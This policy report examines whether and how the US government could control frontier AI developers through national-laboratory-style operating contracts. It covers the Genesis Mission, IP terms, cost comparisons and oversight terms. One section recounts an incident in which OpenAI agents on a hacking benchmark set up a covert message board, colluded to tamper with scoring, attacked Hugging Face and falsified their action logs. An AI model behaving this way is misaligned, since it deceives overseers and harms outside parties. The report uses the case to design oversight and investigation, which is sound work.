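The national laboratories already use some of the most capable AI models, which private companies build and own. Since late 2025 the Department of Energy has involved these companies more in laboratory work through the Genesis Mission. None of them operates a laboratory, and most proposals for stronger public control of AI do not involve a management-and-operating contract.

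### Company models on laboratory machines

OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at all three weapons laboratories would share it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that it had since moved Venado to a classified network and that the machine was running OpenAI's o3 model by August 2025. Planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats.

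OpenAI, a leading developer, was willing to put the weights of a model it owns on a government-owned computer. But it already sold access to the model, o3, so it risked less than it would have with an unreleased one.

Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. In 2025 the AI company xAI had about 200,000 AI chips at a single data centre in Memphis. Venado can run a frontier model but is far too small to train a competitive one. In July 2026 NNSA announced plans for two more Los Alamos supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with newer Nvidia chips (NNSA, 2026).

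The companies also gain from working with the laboratories. CSIS points out that AI developers are running short of good training data. The laboratories hold decades of scientific records and can produce new data by simulating nuclear reactions and ageing materials in great detail.

Anthropic and NNSA have worked together since 2024 to test whether Anthropic's Claude models reveal dangerous nuclear information. NNSA's specialists rely on secret information to judge which answers would help a bomb-maker, so a company could not easily do this testing alone. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had built a filter that identified worrying conversations about nuclear technology with 96 per cent accuracy in early tests.

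In July 2025 the department also chose four of its sites for private AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Companies would lease the land and build at their own expense. As landlord, the government would have little say over the models they trained there unless it wrote conditions into the lease.

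### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and puts the Energy Secretary in charge of a shared platform to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated equipment. Scientists would use it to train large models for particular sciences and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

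Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads the programme. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). That goal is much narrower than controlling the development of general-purpose frontier models.

In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed memorandums with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. Each had either expressed interest or already had projects with the department, according to *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). In *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), OpenAI described its memorandum as a way to explore further work together, which suggests a modest commitment. Terms could vary. FedScoop reported that the start-up Radical AI negotiated changes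 to its memorandum. Google DeepMind promised scientists at all 17 laboratories early access to some of its research tools, according to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*.

By October 2026, 11 partners had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, the chip company AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The Department of Energy ran a $293 million funding round in which large teams had to include a private partner. The programme had 297 projects by the end of its first year (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of them, on subjects such as fusion and nuclear fuel (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on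 AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). According to Zhang, Gil has rejected reports that the department is diverting other research money to the programme.

The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to Genesis's finances. In 1943 the government reimbursed the project's operators for their costs, whereas Genesis relies heavily on voluntary contributions from companies. In *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026), Nilanjan Sengupta of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks says that companies invest first "and then the revenue will flow". Donating computing credits also costs a company less than their face value if its machines would otherwise be idle. A laboratory that builds its research around donated tools may later have to pay for them or start again with another supplier.

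### Who owns what the projects produce

In the order, Trump told the Energy Secretary to set clear policies on ownership. In March 2026, the Department of Energy published model terms for teams that receive Genesis funding, *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). The terms are separate from the 24 memorandums and generally leave ownership with whoever did the work.

| Item | Owner | Rights of others |
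|---|---|---|
| A model that a company brings to the project | The company | Project members may use it for the project only |
| A model or dataset that one party develops alone | That party | Project members may use it for the project and for internal, non-commercial research |
| A model or dataset that the parties develop together | All of them jointly | Same |
| A company's invention | The company, if it claims title | The government may use it free of charge |

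The government also gets a free licence to copy and adapt copyrightable work from the project, within limits on confidential data.

Many projects will take a company's existing model and train it further on scientific data, a process called fine-tuning. The sample terms offer three choices for who owns the resulting weights. The party that did the fine-tuning can own them, the parties can own them jointly, or the company can own the weights for the particular task while the laboratory owns the model's design and training code.

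If Los Alamos fine-tuned a company's model on plutonium data and chose the first option, it would own the new weights but could use them only as the company's licence for the original model allowed. The project's licence for the original model would end with the project, so the laboratory could need the company's permission to run a model it owned.

The parties can also negotiate who may offer a model to others. In one version, the company may deploy the model anywhere in the United States, and for two years the department and the laboratory may share non-public material outside the government only with their contractors. In the other, the department and the laboratory's operator may deploy the model, while the company may use it but not distribute it.

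The government has stronger powers over inventions. The department can make a company license an invention to others if the company fails to put it to use or if health and safety require it. Model weights, the most valuable product of a frontier AI project, are not normally patentable, so this power would probably not cover them.

Before releasing a model that could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, the parties must try to provoke dangerous behaviour from it and assess the results. This leaves much of the judgement to the organisations that built the model. If the project injures someone or damages property, the company generally has to cover the government's liability, whereas at a nuclear laboratory the government indemnifies the operator.

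These terms suit a partnership in which each side keeps its own property. A government that wanted control of a frontier model would have to negotiate very different terms.

### Laboratories that would only test models

Talk of nationalising AI companies revived in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the dispute drew public attention to when a government would decide that a frontier AI developer was too important to leave in private hands, a question previously discussed mostly among AI safety researchers and in classified settings.

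The most modest proposals would leave the developers alone and strengthen the government's ability to test their models. A June 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before its first release to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard for which models are covered and decides which ones meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint existing FFRDCs, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These assessors would not depend on developers for money, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

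The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department. The laboratory would develop ways to measure what models can do, look for security flaws and advise on export controls. It would mostly study models that companies had already trained, though it might build small ones for experiments. A first version with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the proposal cites the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That budget is roughly 2.5 per cent of what NNSA added to the Los Alamos contract in the 2025 fiscal year.

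This proposal cites the legal form that most national laboratories share, the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), and gives NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages, as a successful example. But the government does not have to own an FFRDC's site, so the new laboratory might be contractor-operated without being government-owned.

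Its main argument is about recruitment, as it was in 1946. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers often earn at least five times the cap. An FFRDC could pay more than the civil service and offer researchers more freedom to publish than a company would. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some industry researchers already seek university posts at much lower salaries. An FFRDC would appeal less to such researchers if much of the testing became classified.

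Commerce would also have to show that it had enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work, even though the laboratory would be created because the department lacks expertise. The proposal would partly solve this problem by expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's existing AI testing body, to oversee the laboratory.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in testing run by the Department of Energy. The national laboratories would be obvious places to do the testing, but the bill is more about the power to require tests than about who should operate a laboratory.

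### Public training and government takeover

Other proposals would give the government its own means of training models. In a 2023 *Politico* article, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. He wanted the government to own highly secure data centres, built with help from the leading companies, and to require developers to train and test dangerous models in secure facilities. His plan resembles the contractor-operated model because company researchers would work on government-owned machines, but it concerns safety research rather than the terms of an operating contract.

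In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also invoked the Manhattan Project. It recommended a programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. The government would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and funding. This arrangement is closer to ordinary defence contracting, because companies could do the work in their own laboratories and keep their other customers.

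In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue that the government should own and operate AI infrastructure itself, alongside regulated private companies. Their proposal differs from the national laboratory model, in which the government owns the facilities but contractors operate them.

A detailed plan for turning an existing AI company into a laboratory operator is harder to find. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, came fairly close. It predicted a government-led project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected the leading researchers to move to a secure site, possibly under a joint venture between the government, AI developers and cloud companies. He compared this to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which own their factories and sell to the government. Charles Jennings,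 a former AI executive, argued in *Politico* in 2023 for outright nationalisation and compared AI with atomic energy. The contractor-operated laboratories grew out of the government's monopoly on atomic energy, so his comparison suggests a similar model for AI.

Others want the government to own shares. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 per cent public stake in large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have held early talks with developers about shares or profit-sharing, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At Los Alamos the government owns the laboratory but no part of the company that runs it. With a shareholding, the government would own part of the company, giving the public a share of the profits and perhaps some votes, while the company kept its models and data centres.

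### Gradual control and the case against it

The Cairo Review considers a sudden takeover unlikely and expects "soft nationalization", in which the government gradually gains control while the companies stay private. The government would first demand information and testing, then restrict some training runs and releases. Later it might direct computing power to its own projects and put selected models in secure facilities. Full nationalization would remain a last resort, perhaps after a crisis or a Chinese breakthrough.

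An episode in June 2026 supports this prediction. The government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review concludes that officials and companies improvised the decision, and that nobody had clearly settled who had authority to make it.

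A government that uses many separate powers can act quickly and avoid buying a company, but the limits of its authority may stay unclear. The operating contract has the advantage of making clear which official can change a requirement.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects both full nationalisation and partial ownership. He argues that competition between companies reveals which ideas work, and that government ownership of AI systems would force officials to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He would rather deal with the risks through general regulation and broad taxes.

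His argument is strongest against a single national AI project, which would remove the rivals that might expose its mistakes. It is weaker against a testing laboratory, because developers would still compete with each other. Public ownership also allows some competition. The government founded Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos, though two laboratories with the same customer create much less variety than a market.

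### The voluntary course

For now, the government relies mainly on companies' promises. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before the standards are final.

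The Department of Energy long relied on the laboratory operators' own staff to check spending. An outside auditor should be more independent, but one hired by the company it audits still has a reason to keep that company happy. If an audit finds serious failures, the department can cut an operator's fee or replace the operator. The Accord's voluntary commitments do not give the government comparable power over an AI company.

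## What would have to change for a frontier AI developer to be run this way

Anthropic is the easiest frontier AI developer to use as an example, because it published detailed accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. If the company were to run a laboratory as Triad runs Los Alamos, the government would have to cover far larger costs than it does for any laboratory operator today.

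### The difference in scale

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *2025 Economic Impact on New Mexico* lists a budget of $5.28 billion and a workforce of 16,487, not counting contractors. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives Anthropic's income and spending from its securities filing of 2 November. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) gives the company's headcount and value.

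| | Los Alamos, fiscal year 2025 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 16,487 | 5,300 |
| Spending | $5.28 billion in a year | $17.5 billion in three months |
| Main source of money | Congress | Customers, who paid $17.0 billion in three months |
| Long-term spending commitments | Depend on yearly appropriations | $895.4 billion |
| Value to private investors | None, because the government owns it | $1.5 trillion |

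About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is 13 times the Los Alamos budget for 2025 and ten times the roughly $7 billion that Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* counts for the laboratory in 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments that the stated total excludes.

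Under an operating contract the government would reimburse the company's costs. Some of Anthropic's expenses are not cash, such as the shares it gives to staff. Without share-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations, its operating margin was 15 per cent, so the remaining costs were 85 per cent of revenue. At that rate, a year's costs would be:

0.85 × $16.96 billion × 4 = $57.7 billion

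The Department of Energy's entire budget is roughly $50 billion a year. The estimate is also probably too low, because Anthropic's total expenses rose by about 65 per cent in a single quarter.

Yearly appropriations would make computing more expensive. Federal agencies generally may not promise money that Congress has not yet provided, so unless Congress gave the department special authority to sign long contracts, the laboratory would have to buy more of its computing at short notice. Computing bought that way costs much more than computing under multiyear contracts. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter largely because it spent $5.0 billion on short-notice computing.

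Under the Los Alamos fee formula, the operator would earn at most 2.275 per cent of estimated costs, or about $1.3 billion a year. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter alone. That fee would not justify a $1.5 trillion valuation, so the government would have to buy out the shareholders or leave them a separate business.

### What the government would have to own

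The government owns the land, buildings and equipment at Los Alamos, but Anthropic rents much of its computing from other companies. Its commitment to Google's cloud service alone is about $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If the government bought Anthropic, it would acquire the contract to use Google's machines, not the machines. Google also develops frontier models, so the laboratory would depend on a rival.

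The government would need to own the model weights, the code and data used to train them, and the records of past experiments, because without these it could not hand the work to another operator. It should also own the data centres that hold unreleased models, where it would want its own guards and inspectors, but released models could run on rented machines. The contract would have to state that new weights belong to the government, since the department's current AI terms do not always give it ownership.

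The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. At the price of its share sale, Anthropic would cost about a fifth of annual federal spending. Buying only a copy of the weights would be much cheaper, but the company could then keep developing its own copy outside the laboratory.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier developer, argues that even full ownership would not give the government much of the most valuable knowledge, because it is tacit. Researchers choose settings for a large training run partly by judgement, and often cannot explain why an experiment worked. The government could move chips to another company within weeks, but it could not seize this judgement. In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary who favours a large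 role for the department in AI, accepts that the Manhattan Project is a poor analogy, since private companies already hold the people, the intellectual property and the investment.

### Keeping the staff

The operator would employ the staff, as at Los Alamos, so civil service pay limits would not apply. But a separate law caps how much of each contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse. The cap has recently been between $600,000 and $700,000 a year, with narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills an agency needs.

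Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) puts Anthropic's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month. For 5,300 people, that is over $6 billion a year, more than the entire Los Alamos budget. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026) reports $2 billion in salaries across the six nearby counties. The Anthropic figure probably includes shares, which a government laboratory could not offer.

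Employees also hold an average of about $44 million each in Anthropic shares, though early hires hold far more than most. If the government bought the company at the market price, many of the most experienced researchers would have enough money to retire, but a much lower price would anger the people the government needed to keep.

Money may matter less than these figures suggest. jhallard notes that many leading researchers were already rich and chose their employer for its mission, colleagues and problems. That could help a public laboratory with a purpose they believed in, but it would hurt one that the government had created by force, because researchers who objected could afford to leave. jhallard expects the damage to begin before anyone resigned, as people worked shorter hours and wrote more documents to protect themselves.

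Automation could weaken the staff's position. If AI does most of the research, a laboratory might need only a small group of executives, whom a government can replace more easily than hundreds of specialists. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in its filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. A government that waited might therefore find a developer easier to take over, but the developer would also be more powerful by then.

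### What would happen to the customers

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them each brought over $10 million. Selling Claude in competition with OpenAI's and Google's models would be hard to reconcile with the rule against a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) using its special access to compete with private firms.

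The department has enforced the principle over much smaller matters. In *Debate* (Recht, Reinhardt and Cabana, 2026), Recht and Reinhardt recall that Lawrence Livermore got into serious trouble for setting off explosions for a television documentary, because private firms could have done the work.

The government could avoid the FFRDC rule by using an operating contract without FFRDC status, as it has for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. A federal laboratory would then compete with private companies to sell AI services while taxpayers covered its costs. Its revenue would go to the Treasury by default, so Congress would also have to let the laboratory spend it.

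Ending commercial sales would be legally simpler but would remove roughly $68 billion a year in revenue at the third-quarter rate. Customers would have to find other suppliers. The laboratory would also lose the customer feedback that developers use to train the next model.

A third arrangement would resemble AT&T's at Sandia. Anthropic would keep its business and set up a subsidiary to run a separate government laboratory, which would train its own models and sell nothing to the public. This would avoid a buyout and let customers keep their service. But Anthropic would have a reason to keep its best people and ideas for itself, a conflict AT&T didn't face because it had no competing weapons business. The government would control the laboratory's models but not the company's, so this arrangement would be better suited to secret government work than to controlling all frontier AI.

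### What the laboratories do well

The main argument for contractor operation is still recruitment. The laboratories offer work and equipment that few other employers have, so they can hire scientists whom the civil service would struggle to attract. But in AI, the private companies have the better equipment. Recht and Reinhardt add that the law limits self-directed research to about 6 per cent of a laboratory's budget. The national laboratories together spent about $1 billion on such research in 2025, while the long-term projects of Google's parent company lost $7.5 billion. Congress could raise the limit for an AI laboratory but would then have less control over how the money was spent.

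The laboratories also provide continuity, because specialists can spend a career on one warhead and most of them stay when the operator changes. This matters for weapons that remain in service for decades, but frontier models become outdated within months. The habits that preserve knowledge can also let mistakes persist, as happened in the criticality programme at Los Alamos under successive operators.

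The best evidence for the quality of the laboratories' technical advice comes from the period after September 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear explosive testing. The laboratories then had to assess ageing weapons without setting them off. Their scientists took sample warheads apart, tested the components and built computer simulations, which they checked against data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. The directors reported their conclusions each year, and for three decades no president decided that the stockpile needed an explosive test.

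That record shows that contractor employees can advise the government on a very important question over a long period. Their independence is limited because the laboratories designed the weapons they assess and depend on the programme for money. Los Alamos and Livermore can at least check each other's work. A single AI laboratory would have no equally well-informed rival to check its work. Data from an old model may also reveal little about a new one.

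The same programme produced some of the world's fastest computers. A Sandia machine was the first to perform a trillion calculations a second, in 1996, and one at Los Alamos was the first to reach a thousand trillion, in 2008. El Capitan at Livermore became the world's fastest in 2024. In 2022 Livermore's National Ignition Facility also achieved a fusion reaction that released more energy than its lasers delivered to the target.

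The laboratories have shown that they can manage difficult technical projects, but have not shown that they can do so at the speed or scale of current AI development. The ignition facility opened about seven years late, cost roughly three times its original estimate and missed its first target date for ignition by a decade. Poneman notes that the department developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while chip companies had begun releasing new AI chips every year. The El Capitan supercomputer cost about $600 million, roughly an eighth of what Anthropic spent on short-term computing in one quarter.

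### Nuclear limits and AI tests

Engineers can calculate how much plutonium will start a chain reaction and check the answer against experiments. The limits at Los Alamos were sound, although people broke them. There is no comparable way to calculate a safe limit from an AI model's size or test scores. A test shows how a model behaved under particular conditions, and the model may behave differently under others. An AI agent can also interfere with the test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

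OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. To pass, an agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes these events:

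1. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Some had tasks that were impossible by mistake.
2. On 8 July, agents looking for ways to cheat found that a shared store of software packages revealed what other agents were doing. One agent used the store to create a message board.
3. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them.
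4. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to deceive or tamper with the scoring.
5. By 11 July about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. Inspectors at an AI developer would therefore have to allow for tampering by the agents themselves, as well as the broken instruments and dishonest workers that inspectors at a plutonium plant may face.

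An air gap like those that protect classified networks would have been the most useful laboratory control. Agents on a fully separate network could not have reached Hugging Face, but they could still have built the message board, because the shared store was inside OpenAI's systems. To prevent that, the laboratory would have had to give each agent its own store, applying its need-to-know rules to software as well as people.

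A readiness review before the test might have found the shared store or the impossible tasks, but only if a reviewer had thought to look. Several people at Los Alamos reviewed the procedure that put cat litter in the waste drums, but none checked the chemistry. The rule that anyone may stop dangerous work would have helped only after somebody noticed the attack. An automatic alarm for unexpected communication between agents would have been more reliable.

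The biggest difference would probably have come afterwards. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August. METR's three investigators spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 full records of agents' work. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs, earlier incidents in training or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment and said that its report noted any removals that were important to its conclusions. But METR also acknowledged that some of its editorial decisions reflected a wish not to discourage developers from inviting outside investigators.

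Federal investigators could examine an incident at a government laboratory without being invited. After the WIPP release, the department's board examined both contractors and also criticised federal officials. METR has asked for the power to run the models involved, see complete records, interview staff and search training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Los Alamos contract already promises federal overseers complete access to facilities, information and personnel, which would cover most of what METR requested. Officials would still have to be willing to use that access.

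### An operator that nobody could replace

Even fewer organisations could run a frontier AI laboratory than a nuclear one, so the threat of replacing the operator would be weaker. Other leading developers would be the obvious candidates, but they would be competing with the operator and have a commercial interest in the laboratory's methods. If the government had merged all the leading developers into one project, nobody would be left to take over.

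The staff might not stay if the government replaced the operator. A plutonium specialist at Los Alamos has few other employers, but an AI researcher can join a rival or start a company. The government would therefore find it hard to end the contract even after a serious failure, and the operator would know this when negotiating its fee.

Two laboratories under different operators would help, as Los Alamos and Livermore do for nuclear weapons. Each could test the other's models and take over some of its work in an emergency. But the two might race each other, and at the costs estimated above, a second laboratory of Anthropic's size would need more money than the Department of Energy's present budget.

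### The President's control over the laboratory

Anthropic's current structure divides control among several private groups. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole. The company must also balance investors' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

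An operating contract would give federal officials more authority than these groups over the laboratory's work. Those officials answer to the Energy Secretary, whom the President can dismiss. If the President wanted a model that would help monitor political opponents, the Energy Department could try to order it as a change to the contract. The operator could refuse an unlawful order, but the government would own the weights and could look for someone else to do the work.

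The President already controls nuclear weapons, but they are of little use for governing a country. An advanced AI model could write propaganda, search private messages or do work that officials would refuse to do. Some of the existing checks also depend on the President, who dismissed the department's inspector general and has left the Safety Board without a quorum.

Private control is also dangerous, because voters cannot remove Anthropic's founders or trustees and Congress does not set the company's budget. A public laboratory would be more accountable if Congress wrote the limits into law, as it did when it gave atomic energy to a five-member civilian commission in 1946. The law could ban particular domestic uses and require the department to send every major order to Congress in writing. A contract term would be much weaker, because the government could waive or change it.

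### Contract terms to add

These terms respond to failures at the laboratories, WIPP and OpenAI. Most would also work in a contract with a company that kept its own models.

| Term | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| A specialist from outside the project checks each test environment for ways out before agents start | OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared software store |
| Work under a changed safety procedure waits until everyone who relies on it approves in writing | Los Alamos took the waste certifiers' silence as approval |
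| High-risk work stops if the number of qualified safety testers falls below a set minimum | PF-4 kept operating as its criticality specialists left |
| Operators write down methods well enough for another team to repeat them | Los Alamos relied on its criticality specialists' personal knowledge |
| Records of agents' actions and copies of weights go to a system that neither agents nor project staff can alter | OpenAI's agents falsified records, and Wen Ho Lee copied weapons codes |
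| Federal staff can order the repair of any security fault | Y-12 officials thought they could not intervene over broken equipment |
| The operator receives no notice of security tests | Y-12 guards received a test and its answers in advance |
| The operator reports a suspected theft or escape within 24 hours | Los Alamos took about three weeks to report missing hard drives |
| Outside investigators can examine models, records and staff, and the operator cannot edit their findings | OpenAI could remove material from METR's report |
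| Fines apply on top of fee cuts, and the operator pays them itself | The department imposed no fines for the PF-4 lapses or the WIPP release |
| The operator pays a dismissed whistleblower's salary until the case ends | Stephen Christopher waited more than six years for a ruling |

Some of these terms would have drawbacks. A 24-hour deadline would produce false alarms, which can be very expensive, as when Los Alamos searched in 2004 for disks that had never existed. Requiring a minimum number of testers would let a few people halt the laboratory by resigning, though that might make managers listen to them sooner. Larger fines could drive away non-profit operators, which is why Congress once exempted them from fines.

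The department would also need enough qualified staff to enforce the terms. It already had the power to stop work at PF-4 during the years when the criticality programme was failing.
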